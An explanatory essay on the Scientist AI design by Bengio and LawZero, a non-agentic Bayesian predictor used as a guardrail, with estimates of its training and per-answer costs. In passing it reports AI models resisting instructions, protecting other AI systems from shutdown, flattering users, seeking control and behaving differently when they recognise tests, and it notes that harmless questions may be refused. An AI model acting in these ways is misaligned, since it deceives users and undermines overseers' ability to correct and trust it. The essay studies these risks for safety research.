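# The performance costs of Scientist AI, a non-agentic predictor built on a Bayesian world model

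## What is a Scientist AI, and what would count as its cost?

Scientist AI is a proposed design for advanced artificial intelligence whose central component only estimates the probability of statements written in ordinary language. This component has no goals and takes no actions. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, it receives "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030" and returns 0.05. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues introduced the design in February 2025 in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. The paper's lead author, Yoshua Bengio, is a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal and a winner of the 2018 Turing Award.

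In June 2025 Bengio launched LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit, to build the system, with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. LawZero expects a Scientist AI to oversee other AI systems, contribute to scientific work and improve the understanding of AI risks.

The leading AI companies are instead building agents, AI systems that choose actions to reach goals. Bengio's proposal gives up part of the training that produces such agents, in return for an argument that the result will be safe.

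### Goals that nobody chose

Developers train today's leading models in two stages. In pretraining, a neural network learns to imitate an enormous body of human writing. Then, in reinforcement learning, developers reward outputs or actions that lead to good results, which makes similar behaviour more likely. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, Bengio distinguishes three uses of reinforcement learning: rewarding chains of reasoning that end in a correct answer, tasks completed with software tools or through dealings with people, and behaviour that human raters approve of.

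Bengio thinks that both stages of training can give a model goals that no developer wrote down. People wrote the training text while pursuing their own aims, so a network that learns to reproduce the text also learns to reproduce goal-seeking, including self-preservation. When reinforcement learning rewards something as vague as approval, flattery often scores better than truth, so the model learns sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Training for success at tasks can also favour staying in operation and gaining control, because both are useful steps towards almost any task. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) calls the outcome "implicit agency", meaning goal-directed behaviour that the designers never specified and may be unable to detect in the system's stated outputs.

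The part about imitation is more disputable. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio in 2026 for the podcast of the careers-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, was surprised that Bengio put it first, given how much effort companies put into making agents deliberately. Bengio answered with experiments in which models acted against instructions and protected other AI systems from shutdown. It is hard to see what reward that behaviour would earn, whereas people do protect their own kind. It is reasonable to infer that the models learned it by imitating people, but the inference works by elimination, and Bengio himself offers his causal account as a set of hypotheses. He argues that even a 1% chance of catastrophe is too high and that repairs made to a model after training come with no strong assurance, but he does not claim that the companies' present methods will fail.

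### One question, from raw text to answer

An example shows how the 2026 design is supposed to work. Suppose a user asks whether valerian root helps people with insomnia fall asleep faster. Shops, bloggers and patients all repeat the claim that it does, and the clinical trials disagree.

The process starts with the training data. An ordinary language model is trained on the valerian claim thousands of times as plain text and learns that people write such things. LawZero would first rewrite the text to mark "someone said X" differently from "X is true", a step called contextualization. A forum post would become a record of a communication act: a named user wrote, on a certain site and date, that valerian cured their insomnia. That record is true whether or not valerian does anything. The conclusions of a journal article would be treated the same way, because they are also claims. Only direct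 measurements, the outputs of executed programs and proven statements would be marked as facts, so the sleep times recorded in a trial could enter as facts, but the researchers' summary of them could not.

The Predictor, the neural network at the core of the design, then trains on the rewritten data. It takes a statement y and a context x and returns Q(y | x), its estimate of the probability that y is true given x. The training target is the Bayesian posterior P₀(y | x, D), the probability that results from updating a set of starting beliefs, P₀, on the whole dataset, D. These starting beliefs favour simple causal explanations. To approximate the target, the Predictor needs a world model, a learned account of how the world works that it can use to make predictions.

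Nobody in the dataset directly observes whether valerian works, so "valerian works" is a latent variable, a statement whose truth the system must infer. An example with invented numbers shows why repetition should count for little. The odds that valerian works start even. A remedy of this kind becomes popular online with probability 0.95 if it works and 0.90 if it does not, so its popularity multiplies the odds by 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06. The measured sleep times had a probability of 0.2 if valerian works and 0.6 if it does not, which multiplies the odds by a third. The odds end at about 0.35 to 1, a probability of 26%. More people repeating the claim would not change this result, because the calculation counts all the online talk as a single event with common causes, such as folklore and advertising. A Predictor that counted each post as independent evidence would reach a very different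 number, so its accuracy depends heavily on learning from the source information who copied whom.

*The Scientist AI*, LawZero's non-technical overview by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, makes the same point with the example of an internet flooded with claims that the Earth is flat. A model pretrained on this data in the ordinary way would repeat the claim, whereas a model trained on contextualized data would only learn more about the people who make it.

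Another component, the Explainer, is a model trained to propose latent statements that could explain a record or a query. For the forum post, it might propose that the writer expected the remedy to work, or that the site's sponsor sells it. Whenever a record reports a claim, the Explainer must include the truth of that claim among its proposals. Without this rule, the Predictor could do well in training by modelling only what people say, and in most subjects outside mathematics and the measured sciences it would get hardly any practice at judging what is true. The Predictor then assigns probabilities to the proposed statements. The system can answer a user's question directly from the network or, using more computation, average over several sets of proposed statements, which it can also show to the user as its reasoning.

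All this assumes that the network gives "valerian works" its intended meaning in the factual form, and does not revert to estimating what a person would say. Bengio and colleagues argue that one shared meaning is the simplest way to explain paraphrases, translations, measurements and contradictions together. They treat this as a premise to test, and suggest, for example, comparing answers to the same claim in its factual and reported forms. In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) was asked in late 2025 which part of the programme might prove hardest. He named this one, saying that the meaning of the latent statements might drift and that he could not completely rule that out.

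The design differs most from current practice in its rule of consequence invariance, which says that training must never reward the Predictor for what happens after people use its answers. Suppose people who hear that valerian works sleep better for that reason alone. A high estimate that valerian works would then help to make itself true, and a system rewarded for the later success of its forecasts could learn to steer events instead of describing them. The rule therefore covers the training objective, the updates to the network and the choice among its saved versions. Developers may record what happened after deployment and add it to the dataset for a later training run, but only as ordinary evidence.

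The Predictor may still forecast the effects of its own answers. In training it learns to treat a released answer as an intervention from outside, written do(answer = q), and to estimate what would follow. Before releasing a number the system looks for a q such that

q = Q(y | x, do(answer = q)),

that is, an estimate that still holds once the user has heard it. For valerian there might be two such numbers, a low one for users whom the system leaves sceptical and a higher one for users whom it encourages. The choice then falls to the scaffold, the ordinary, inspectable code that calls the Predictor and other tools and decides what to do with the results. Its criteria must be explicit and open to audit. Any agency in the system is supposed to sit in this code, where people can read it.

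The last step before release is the guardrail, a use of the Predictor in which it estimates the harm of an answer or action, so that the scaffold can block it if the estimate passes a threshold. The designers name a harmful event H, for example that a user abandons an effective treatment and is seriously injured. The Predictor estimates the probability of H if the answer goes out and the probability of H if the system stays silent. The scaffold compares the two as log-odds, where logit p = ln(p / (1 − p)):

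added risk = logit Q(H | answer released) − logit Q(H | nothing released).

Negative values count as zero. If the estimates for valerian were 0.0011 with the answer and 0.0010 without it, the added risk would be about 0.095. With a threshold of 0.5, the user would receive the 26% figure. In LawZero's example of a withheld answer, a user asks whether certain steps would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% chance that they would and a 30% chance that releasing this figure leads to harm, so the scaffold returns the symbol "noprediction". Withholding an answer because the estimated risk or the uncertainty is too high is called abstention.

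In the comparison, giving no answer counts as the safe choice. That is often false in medicine, where a patient who gets no answer may do something worse than one who gets an uncertain answer. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge the problem and leave such settings to separate analysis.

### What the safety theorem promises

In exchange for these restrictions, the 2026 paper offers a theorem that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor. "Dangerous" has a precise meaning here. Fix a harmful event H and a limit on acceptable risk. A Predictor is dangerous if its use, with the guardrail in place, would raise the log-odds of H above that limit over the whole course of its deployment, compared with a system that never answers. At every step of training, the theorem states,

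probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R.

The definitions of R and C group randomly initialized Predictors into bands with nearly equal training loss, which measures how far a Predictor is from the Bayesian posterior. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply the dangerous share within a band.

The argument that R is small is that serious harm of this kind requires many errors, all in the same direction. Bengio and colleagues imagine a Predictor that guards a mental-health chatbot, where doing severe damage would require it to pass 100 harmful turns of conversation for each of 100 users. If one Predictor in a hundred made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They call this number illustrative, and it should not be given much weight, because the errors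 of neural networks are seldom independent. One misconception about how dependence on a chatbot develops could produce all 10,000 errors. The theorem does not assume independence, but without it nobody knows how small R is, and they concede in an appendix that the estimated rarity can collapse if the harmful errors barely affect the training loss.

Consequence invariance is the reason to expect a small C. No training signal depends on what a Predictor's answers bring about, so nothing directs training towards the dangerous ones. Training could concentrate on them only through an accidental correlation with something it does reward. Consequence invariance therefore removes the most obvious source of danger, but it does not quantify the risk from accidental correlations.

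The proof takes only a few lines of algebra once C is assumed to be bounded, so the result depends mainly on its assumptions. Nobody can compute C or R directly in practice. Researchers could refute a claim that R is small by finding many dangerous Predictors at one level of loss, but failing to find them would not establish the claim. The starting beliefs and the data must also be neutral, not rigged to steer the answers. Finally, even a perfect Bayesian posterior must stay within the risk limit when it works behind the guardrail. It might not, because many releases that are acceptable one at a time could add up to an unacceptable total risk.

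Readers who doubt the bound on C can use a weaker result in the paper that doesn't assume it. As computation grows, the Predictor approaches the posterior and inherits whatever safety the posterior has behind the guardrail. Under this result, safety depends on the amount of computation, but the result gives no figure for how much is enough.

The theorem covers only the danger of hidden goals arising within the Predictor. It does not cover errors caused by thin data or too little computation, so it would still hold if the valerian trials were badly run and the honest answer of 26% were wrong. It also does not cover deliberate misuse, adversarial queries, interactions between Predictors, or agents built on top of a Predictor. The system's internal representations might also contain knowledge that never appears in its statements, a problem the paper claims only to reduce.

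A statement that accompanied the paper, LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), concludes that there is "no trade-off between accuracy and safety". The argument is that, within the design, the honesty that makes a Predictor accurate also makes coordinated deception unlikely. The theorem does not establish whether a Scientist AI is as accurate, fast or useful as a model trained in the usual way. The conclusion is therefore not a claim that the design has no performance costs, though it is easily misread as one.

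### From a system without agency to the core of an agent

The proposal and its costs have changed since February 2025. The original version had two parts, a world model that generated theories to explain the data and an "inference machine" that used those theories to answer questions. Bengio and colleagues analysed agency as a combination of intelligence, goal-directedness and the ability to affect the world. They meant to keep the intelligence, eliminate the goals and limit the outputs to probabilities. They expected the system to serve as a tool for human scientists, a guardrail on other companies' agents, and a research aid for safely building still more capable AI. They planned to fine-tune an existing frontier model as a guardrail in the short term, and to train a system from scratch on the Bayesian objective in the longer term.

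That paper described turning a Scientist AI into an agent as a form of misuse. Someone could repeatedly ask the system what to do to achieve a goal, carry out its answers and feed back the results. The paper called for technical guardrails, security measures and laws to deal with this.

By November 2025 Bengio was describing the Predictor as a building block for safe agents, though he gave no details. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, he said that he could have communicated the idea better and that he had concentrated on predictors without agency while the world was demanding and building agents. After the guardrail, the next step in the programme is now an agent with the same kind of safety guarantee. It would choose its actions by using the Predictor to estimate how likely each one is to achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal. Wiblin remarked that critics of the plan had once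 pointed to how easily the Predictor could be turned into an agent. Bengio agreed that he now basically intended to do this, with protections against a policy that learns to exploit the guardrail's errors.

So the loop that was considered a hazard in 2025 is part of the plan in 2026, with a safety goal written into the question. The published theorem does not yet cover an agent built this way, which is the version customers are most likely to want. Bengio and colleagues put the design of such an agent beyond the scope of their paper, and LawZero lists agentic extensions among its current research.

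The Predictor has three uses, and the loss in performance differs among them. In question answering, a person or program asks how probable a statement is, such as whether a drug will treat a lung disease, and acts on the answer. As a guardrail, the Predictor judges actions proposed by an agent that another developer trained by ordinary means. As an agent core, it supplies the judgments that a scaffold or a specially trained policy uses to choose actions.

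### What counts as a cost

The performance cost of a design is what it loses in capability, speed or money compared with an ordinary model trained with the same data and compute. Matching data and compute matters because LawZero is far smaller than the frontier AI companies. If a small Scientist AI lost to a large commercial model, the result would mostly reflect the difference in budgets. The ordinary model should be one trained with reinforcement learning, since that is the version people use. Compared with a model that had only been pretrained, a Scientist AI could seem to lose almost nothing while still lacking most of what makes current agents useful.

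Bengio and colleagues use part of this yardstick. They argue that a Predictor close to its training target keeps all the information needed to predict the next word of a text, with the same architecture, dataset and compute as a standard language model, because contextualization adds labels and removes nothing. They present this as an engineering requirement and have not verified it by experiment. The claim also covers only next-word prediction, not the skills that models later acquire from reinforcement learning. Direct measurements will have to wait for a working system. The 2026 paper specifies what contextualization must achieve but supplies no finished algorithm, and Fornasiere and colleagues describe work proceeding one component at a time, at increasing scales.

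A loss could arise at several points:

- Training. Someone must rewrite the whole corpus and train an Explainer alongside the Predictor. The full design also forbids starting from an existing language model, so it cannot reuse the pretraining that others have already paid for.
- Computation per answer, also called inference compute, which is what a developer spends each time someone uses the trained model. The valerian answer took at least three queries to the Predictor, one for the estimate and two for the harm, before any work by the Explainer.
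- Capability. At equal expense, the answers may simply be worse, because the Predictor never learns from the results of acting.
- Refusals. Each abstention on a harmless question is a loss to the person who asked it.
- Tasks out of reach. A probability is not a letter, a program or a booked flight, and something else must produce these. Fornasiere and colleagues also suggest that public users should not be able to ask how an agent would behave, which would rule out a question such as what an expert chemist would do in the user's position.

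Some of these losses can be traded for others. Using more computation per answer can reduce the uncertainty that leads to refusals. Loosening the guardrail threshold also reduces refusals, but accepts more of the risk the design is meant to avoid. The mix of losses also depends on how the system is used. A guardrail never has to write the program it inspects, but the agent must wait for its verdict. An agent core has to find good actions as well as judge them.

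## What would it cost to train one?

Bengio expects a Scientist AI to cost about as much to train as an ordinary model of the same size. "I don't expect the cost to be really significantly different," he told 80,000 Hours in April 2026, because only the training objective and the data processing would change. This is a forecast by the project's leader, and no published training run tests it. Parts of it can still be checked by estimating the cost of each change.

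### What carries over from ordinary training

Training a Scientist AI would have much in common with training today's language models. The Predictor can use whatever network architecture works best, currently the transformer, which those models also use. Developers would train it on the same raw text by the usual method, stochastic gradient descent, which slightly adjusts the network's weights after each batch of examples to reduce the error. If companies find a way to give models better memory, LawZero could use it directly. By contrast, Bengio thinks most other work on AI that is safe by design would require a full redesign. A Scientist AI also skips reinforcement learning, which saves whatever a company spends on that stage.

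Developers would have to refit their scaling laws, the rules they use to decide how large a network to build for a given budget and how much text to train it on. The existing laws were fitted to many small training runs of networks that predict the next word, and Scientist AI would have a different objective. The small runs needed are cheap, but they take time and may turn up new problems.

### Rewriting the corpus

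Bengio and colleagues have not finished an algorithm for contextualization or estimated its cost. The cheapest version would treat each source as a whole. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that engineers would decide, for each database, whether to treat its contents as verified and which syntax to use, so nobody would have to judge individual statements. They would enter a library of machine-checked proofs as facts and everything from a web forum as things that people wrote. Text that makes no claim, such as "Hello!", would also become a record that a certain person said it.

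Software can attach such labels at almost no cost. The statements stay in ordinary language and only the labels have a fixed form, so the software does not have to translate human knowledge into a formal language, which researchers have tried to do for decades with little success.

Labelling whole sources is probably not enough, though. The Explainer must always consider whether a reported claim is true, so a model has to read each document and pick out its claims. A forum thread may quote a news story that quotes a company. Many web pages carry no author or date, the same press release may appear on hundreds of sites, and some information about where claims came from no longer exists. In the valerian example, the answer depended on treating all the online enthusiasm as one event with common causes. That would be much harder if the pipeline didn't record who copied whom.

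Rob Wiblin suggested in the interview that existing language models could do the labelling, and Bengio replied that this was the plan. Rough arithmetic gives an idea of the cost. A network with M weights performs about 2M operations for each token (a word or piece of a word) that it reads or writes. Training a network with N weights takes about 6N operations per token. If a language model reads a corpus of T tokens and writes out a new version of the same length, then

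cost of rewriting ÷ cost of training = 4MT ÷ 6NT = 2M ÷ 3N.

If the rewriting model and the Predictor have 10 billion weights each, rewriting adds two thirds to the computation. If the Predictor has a trillion weights, the same rewriting model adds less than 1%, and a 100-billion-weight one adds about 7%. The added cost in dollars could be several times higher than these percentages suggest, because chips work less efficiently when a model generates text than when it trains. Even so, contextualization looks like a minor expense for a frontier model and a large one for a small experiment. Developers pay for it once per corpus, however many models they train on the result.

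The labels add computation to every training run. If each 60-token record gains 15 tokens for its source, venue and date, the corpus grows by 25%, and so does the computation for one pass through it. Labelling longer passages would reduce this increase, but the labels would show less precisely who said what.

Cheap rewriting may also be less accurate. Bengio and colleagues expect occasional errors, such as a mistaken observation entered as a fact, and want the system to respond by being less certain and abstaining more often. Spending less on the data could therefore lead to more abstentions. They also acknowledge that an attacker might target the contextualizer.

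### A new objective, and an Explainer to train

Ordinary pretraining uses computation efficiently. A transformer that reads a document of 1,000 tokens makes about 1,000 predictions in a single pass, and each yields a correction to the weights. The Predictor returns one probability for one statement, so it will learn less from the same amount of computation unless engineers find a way to score many statements in a single pass.

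Another difficulty is that every record in the contextualized dataset is true, if only in the sense that somebody wrote the words. A network could therefore agree with all the records by calling every statement true, without having learned anything. The formal model in the 2026 paper avoids this by also treating as evidence the fact that a particular statement, rather than another possible one, appeared in the dataset. The Predictor then has to account for a choice among an enormous number of possible statements, much as a language model does when it predicts a word.

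Bengio and colleagues require an objective that reaches its minimum only when the Predictor matches the Bayesian posterior on every query, but they leave the choice of formula open. Nobody can compute the posterior for a corpus of this size, so in practice the objective must reward answers that fit the records and agree with one another. Checking for agreement takes extra queries. For example, the training program has to query both "valerian works" and "valerian does not work" to check whether the network's probabilities for them add up to 1.

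The Explainer probably adds more. Take the forum post about valerian again. In training, the Explainer might propose three latent statements: that valerian works, that the writer expected it to work, and that the site's sponsor sells it. The Predictor estimates the probability of each, and then the probability of the post given all three. That makes four evaluations where ordinary training needs one. Two sets of explanations make eight. If the system did this for every record, the computation would rise eightfold, without counting the Explainer's own writing. If it did this for one record in ten, the total would be

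0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 8 = 1.7

times the original. These numbers are invented, and good engineering could reduce them, for instance by putting the explanation and the record in one sequence so that a single pass scores everything. But the share of records that get a full explanation could easily matter more to the training bill than the rewriting does.

Bengio and colleagues describe the Explainer as a way to save computation. It uses less than an exact Bayesian calculation, which would have to add up the results for every possible set of latent statements, but more than ordinary pretraining, which has no latent statements. It compares more favorably with the full training of a commercial model, which also uses computation to generate long chains of reasoning during reinforcement learning.

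The Predictor also has to be trained on questions that rarely appear in ordinary text, such as how likely a specific harm is if the system releases a given answer. The designers have to reserve a minimum share of training for these harm questions. If they reserved 5%, either the Predictor would get 5% less training on everything else or the run would cost about 5% more.

### Can the Predictor still predict the next word?

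The Predictor must also learn as much as a language model does. In Claim 4.9 of the 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues argue that it keeps all the information needed for next-word prediction. Their later claims about capability depend on this one, which they support with a construction that recovers a language model's predictions from the Predictor's answers.

The construction is simple. Take a post that begins with the words s = "Valerian helped me fall". For each token t that might come next, form the statement

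A(t) = "the post is s t c₁" or "the post is s t c₂" or "the post is s t c₃" or …,

where c₁, c₂, c₃ and so on are all the ways in which the post could end. A(t) is true if the next token is t, whatever follows it. The Predictor then returns Q(A(t) | the post begins with s). Exactly one token comes next, so the probabilities for "asleep", "over" and every other candidate should add up to 1. Together they form the distribution that a language model produces.

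This is convincing as a statement about information, because contextualization keeps the words of the post and a perfect Predictor would know how such posts continue. In practice, a language model produces the whole distribution in one pass, whereas a program with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens would have to put 100,000 questions to the Predictor. It could do better by numbering the tokens and asking about one binary digit at a time, which takes 17 questions, since 2¹⁷ is about 131,000. The paper also accepts that a real Predictor will never represent a fully consistent set of probabilities, so the answers might not add up to 1. Engineers could instead add a second output that predicts tokens directly, but they would then have to show that this did not bring back the imitation that the design is meant to avoid.

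The larger gap in the argument concerns learning. Two datasets can contain the same information, yet one can be much harder to learn from. A list of large numbers contains the same information as a list of their prime factors, but factoring the numbers takes far more work than multiplying the factors. Claim 4.9 applies to a Predictor that already approximates its target well, but the question here is how much training it takes to get there. The argument's conclusion is that the same architectures, dataset and compute would be enough, but nothing in the construction supports the part about compute. A network of limited size that must also judge what is true may learn the phrasing of forum posts more slowly.

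The Scientist AI might also learn faster. Knowing that a supplement shop wrote a text makes its next sentence easier to predict, and the labels give the network this kind of information. Bengio also argues that whether a claim is true helps explain many texts, so a network that works this out will predict them all better. When Wiblin asked him to compare the two kinds of model given equal data and compute, he said he would expect the Scientist AI to be more capable.

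A laboratory could easily test the claim by training both kinds of network at several sizes on the same text and recording how much computation each needs to reach the same accuracy at predicting the next word. If the Predictor needed even 1.3 times as much computation, a US$2 billion training run would cost an extra US$600 million, more than all the funding LawZero has announced.

### Why the guarantees require a fresh start

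Developers who want a modified model usually fine-tune an existing one by continuing its training on a smaller set of new data, which costs a small fraction of the original run. The full Scientist AI design rules out fine-tuning, partly because an existing model has already been trained on an enormous amount of unlabelled text, in which "valerian works" is just something people write. Fine-tuning would have to change that meaning with comparatively little data. A network trained on labelled data from the beginning has no earlier meaning to replace.

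The safety theorem also depends on the starting point. Its argument starts from randomly initialized networks, which could carry out a long and harmful plan only by an extraordinary coincidence. Fine-tuning starts from a single network that is already competent. In the bound C × R, R is the share of dangerous Predictors at the starting point, so with fine-tuning it is 1 if that network is dangerous and 0 if it is not. Using the bound then requires already knowing whether the network is dangerous, which is what the theorem was supposed to establish. Bengio believes that imitating human text can give a network hidden goals, so he cannot simply assume that R is 0.

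He still thinks fine-tuning is worth doing. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he proposed continuing to train a strong existing model with the Scientist AI objective and the rewritten data, and said the result was "probably going to be fine anyway". He would prefer to start with a model that has been pretrained but has not gone through reinforcement learning.

The argument that such a model is safe would depend on tests of its behaviour, but Bengio warns in the same interview that the most advanced models recognize tests and behave differently in them. Choosing a model that has not yet been trained with reinforcement learning should reduce the problem. Still, he proposed a new design partly to avoid relying on such tests.

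Training from scratch may also be a recurring expense, because the theorem covers only one training run on one fixed dataset. Bengio said that a Scientist AI would currently need retraining or fine-tuning to absorb new observations, and that he hopes to use the continual-learning methods that companies and universities are developing. Ordinary models also go out of date, but their developers have no such theoretical guarantee to preserve when they fine-tune them.

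### The two planned comparisons

LawZero intends to measure the performance costs in two ways. The first is to train models with fewer than about 10 billion weights from scratch, using the new objective and data format. Researchers would then compare the capability and honesty of each one with those of an open-weight model (one whose weights anybody can download) of the same size, trained on the same data. This is close to a fair comparison, although it would not show what reinforcement learning adds to a commercial model. It also requires an ordinary model whose training text is public, and many developers release the weights without the text.

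LawZero can afford this experiment. Training a network with 10 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10¹⁰ × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²³ operations. A chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would need roughly 420,000 hours, which costs about US$1 million at US$2.50 an hour. Even if the new objective and the Explainer multiplied that cost by eight, and rewriting the corpus added several million dollars, LawZero could pay for it many times over. Interpreting the result is harder, because a loss in performance at 10 billion weights might shrink or grow at a trillion. A test at one size would therefore be weak evidence about a frontier model, but tests at several sizes would at least show whether the loss shrinks or grows with size.

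In the second comparison, researchers would fine-tune a larger existing model and test it repeatedly during training. Bengio hopes that deception will fall as fine-tuning increases, while capability stays level. This model would be much more competent than the small ones, and closer to something a company could deploy.

LawZero's researchers have already had trouble with the capability half of that curve. They found that most open-weight models lose points on standard benchmarks after a little fine-tuning on anything. Bengio's explanation is that the developers had in effect trained their models for the benchmarks, so almost any change disturbs that preparation. He did not give figures or name the models. Forgetting is another possible explanation, since a network trained on new material often gets worse at things it could do before.

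Under either explanation, simply comparing scores before and after fine-tuning would be misleading. Suppose a model's benchmark score falls from 70 to 62 after fine-tuning with the Scientist AI objective. If another copy of the model, fine-tuned for the same number of steps on ordinary text with the ordinary objective, falls to 63, then only one of the eight points lost is due to the new method. Any result LawZero publishes should include this kind of control, as well as some new test questions that the original developers could not have prepared for. Bengio said his team still had to find a way around the problem but was confident that it could.

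### Money and time

Bengio told 80,000 Hours that training a full-scale model from scratch would take billions of dollars. He expects a Scientist AI to cost about the same as an ordinary model, so this is also his estimate of what frontier training costs now. At the time, LawZero had raised about US$35 million from philanthropists, and the Canadian government had already signed a letter of intent to support it in February 2026. *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio's research lab seeks money to expand* (Hemmadi, 2026) reported that the organization was then starting a campaign to grow to more than 200 staff. LawZero (2026) says that the chip company NVIDIA donated computing resources in July for training and evaluating core components of the system.

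Canada and Germany committed the largest sum, up to C$300 million, in September 2026 (LawZero, 2026). The money will pay for more researchers, an office in Berlin and dedicated computing in Canada with the data-centre companies Hypertec and 5C (Riehl, 2026, *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*).

The C$300 million grant is about US$216 million at 72 US cents to the Canadian dollar, or roughly a tenth of the price of a US$2 billion training run. Much of it will go to staff. Employing 200 people at US$200,000 a year each would cost US$120 million over three years and leave less than half of the grant for computing. LawZero can therefore test whether its method works at small and perhaps medium scale, but it cannot build a competitor to the leading models by itself. Bengio agrees, and he plans to produce a proof of concept and then persuade companies,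 governments or philanthropists to pay for the full version. He thinks a guardrail might need less computation because it specializes in predicting harm, whereas an agent would need about as much as the best models of the day.

The timetable may be a bigger problem than the budget. In April 2026, Bengio listed the contextualization pipeline and a small or fine-tuned guardrail as the short-term goals, and said the agent might take years. In November, Be Giant reported that LawZero planned to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. LawZero does not appear to have released the pipeline or a prototype in the meantime.

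A delay can be compared with a training overhead. If the computation used to train the best ordinary models grows fourfold each year, a Scientist AI that needs 1.5 times as much computation to reach a given level would be about three and a half months behind (ln 1.5 ÷ ln 4 ≈ 0.29 years). At the same growth rate, if LawZero spent two years on development while its own computing stayed the same, it would fall behind by a further factor of 16 in computation. None of this lag counts as a performance cost of the design, because the definition assumes equal data and compute, but a company deciding what to deploy would still have to consider it.

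Fine-tuning would shorten the delay, because LawZero could apply its data and objective to each new open-weight model as it appeared. Bengio wants an "anytime answer", a programme that offers something useful whenever time runs out and stronger guarantees if there is more time. He accepts that the mathematics will probably not apply to the early versions.

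## How much computation does each answer need?

Developers train a Scientist AI once, but each question it answers takes additional computation. The amount could range from one pass through the network to generating several million tokens, depending on how the system approximates a calculation that nobody can do exactly.

### A sum with too many terms

The Bayesian posterior for a question is an average over every possible explanation. In symbols,

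P(y | x) = Σ P(z | x) × P(y | x, z),

where the sum runs over every way z in which the unobserved facts could have turned out. In their 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with wet grass. It is easy to say how likely the grass is to be wet if it has rained. To say how likely it is to have rained if the grass is wet, one must also consider snow, sleet and whether somebody turned on the sprinklers. Each further yes-or-no fact doubles the number of cases. Thirty facts give about a billion combinations, and 300 give about 2 × 10⁹⁰, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A Predictor that works with statements in ordinary language doesn't even have a fixed list of facts.

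A simple world model does not make the sum easy. The rules of Go fit on one page, yet nobody can compute perfect play.

Statisticians often approximate such sums with Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), which moves step by step from one explanation to another and spends more time on the probable ones. MCMC must start again for each question, and it can stay near one good explanation for a long time without finding a very different one. Bengio and colleagues prefer amortized inference, which trains a network to give the result of the sum directly, so most of the computation happens during training.

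A network can learn to give the result of a sum without computing the sum. For example, a program can sample a million mornings from a world model, each with its own weather, sprinkler use and grass condition. The network receives only whether the grass is wet and outputs a probability of rain, which is scored with a rule that heavily penalizes confident errors. If it rained on 700 of every 1,000 wet mornings, the network gets its best average score on those mornings by answering 0.7, the same answer the full sum would give. After training, each answer takes one pass through the network.

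The 2025 paper proposes training on synthetic examples of this kind, drawn from the system's own world model. At the time, researchers had tried these methods only on narrow subjects, with networks much smaller than frontier models.

### A fast answer and a slow one

The Predictor can answer in a single pass. In the 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues compare this to quick human intuition and expect the answers to be incoherent at times. In the slow mode, the system uses the Predictor's probabilities to draw a truth value for each of the Explainer's latent statements, then asks the Predictor for the probability of y given those values. If it does this K times and averages the results,

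Q(y | x) ≈ (1/K) × [Q(y | x, z₁) + Q(y | x, z₂) + … + Q(y | x, z_K)].

A test item from Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, shows the calculation on a small scale. Several sources report on whether a fictional textile plant will close, and nobody knows whether one of them, a gazette, is careful or careless. It is careful with probability 0.258. The plant closes with probability 0.114 if the gazette is careful and 0.374 if it is careless, so the answer is

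0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307.

With one latent statement, the system can simply add up both cases. With forty, it has to sample.

Sampling adds a random error of about σ/√K, where σ is the standard deviation of the probabilities being averaged. For the textile plant, σ is about 0.11, so 32 samples would give 0.307 with an error of about 0.02. Halving the error would take four times as many samples, or 128.

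If the Explainer writes a 300-token chain for each of 32 samples, producing one probability takes 32 × 300 = 9,600 tokens. These figures are illustrative, because Bengio and colleagues give no token counts and no value for K beyond "a small set". At US$10 per million tokens, the answer would cost about 10 cents. The chains do not depend on one another, so they can run at the same time. At 100 tokens a second per chain, that would take three seconds instead of 96.

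The slow mode should matter less as the Predictor improves. If the Predictor's probabilities were perfectly consistent, the average over any set of latent statements would equal the direct answer, so the extra computation would change nothing. The training objective penalizes inconsistency, so developers can to some extent use extra computation to improve coherence either in training or at each question. Some questions will probably remain too hard for one pass. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a mathematical conjecture, where a good proof sketch can justify more confidence than a direct guess.

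More samples reduce only the random error. If the Predictor's direct answer ignores an important fact and the Explainer never proposes it, sampling 32,000 chains instead of 32 will not correct the omission. A related method called Large Language Bayes has the same weakness. It asks a language model to write candidate statistical models of a problem and weights each by how well it predicted the data. *Stacking-Based Weighting for Large Language Bayes in M-Open Settings* (2026) points out that the standard weights assume one of the candidates is adequate. If none is, a large dataset can give nearly all the weight to the least bad candidate, which makes the answer look more certain than it should.

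### Estimating a one-in-a-thousand harm

Small probabilities are expensive to estimate by sampling. Suppose that releasing an answer leads to a serious injury once in 1,000 cases. The crudest method is to have the system imagine n complete futures and count the injuries. For an event of probability p, the relative error of the count is √((1 − p)/(np)), so a 30% error requires

n = 0.999 ÷ (0.001 × 0.3²) ≈ 11,100 futures.

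At 300 tokens each, that is 3.3 million tokens, or US$33 for one estimate. The estimate would also be too imprecise for a guardrail, which compares two of them. If each had an independent error of 30%, the difference in log-odds would have an error of about 0.42, nearly as large as the threshold of 0.5 in the valerian example.

The system needs fewer samples if it averages the risk in each imagined future instead of counting injuries. If half the futures carry a risk of 0.0005 and the other half 0.0015, three samples are enough for the same precision. The reduction is smaller when the risk is concentrated in a small group. Suppose all of it comes from the 1% of users who also take a certain second drug, and 10% of them are injured. Most samples then contain no risk, and the system needs about 1,100 samples.

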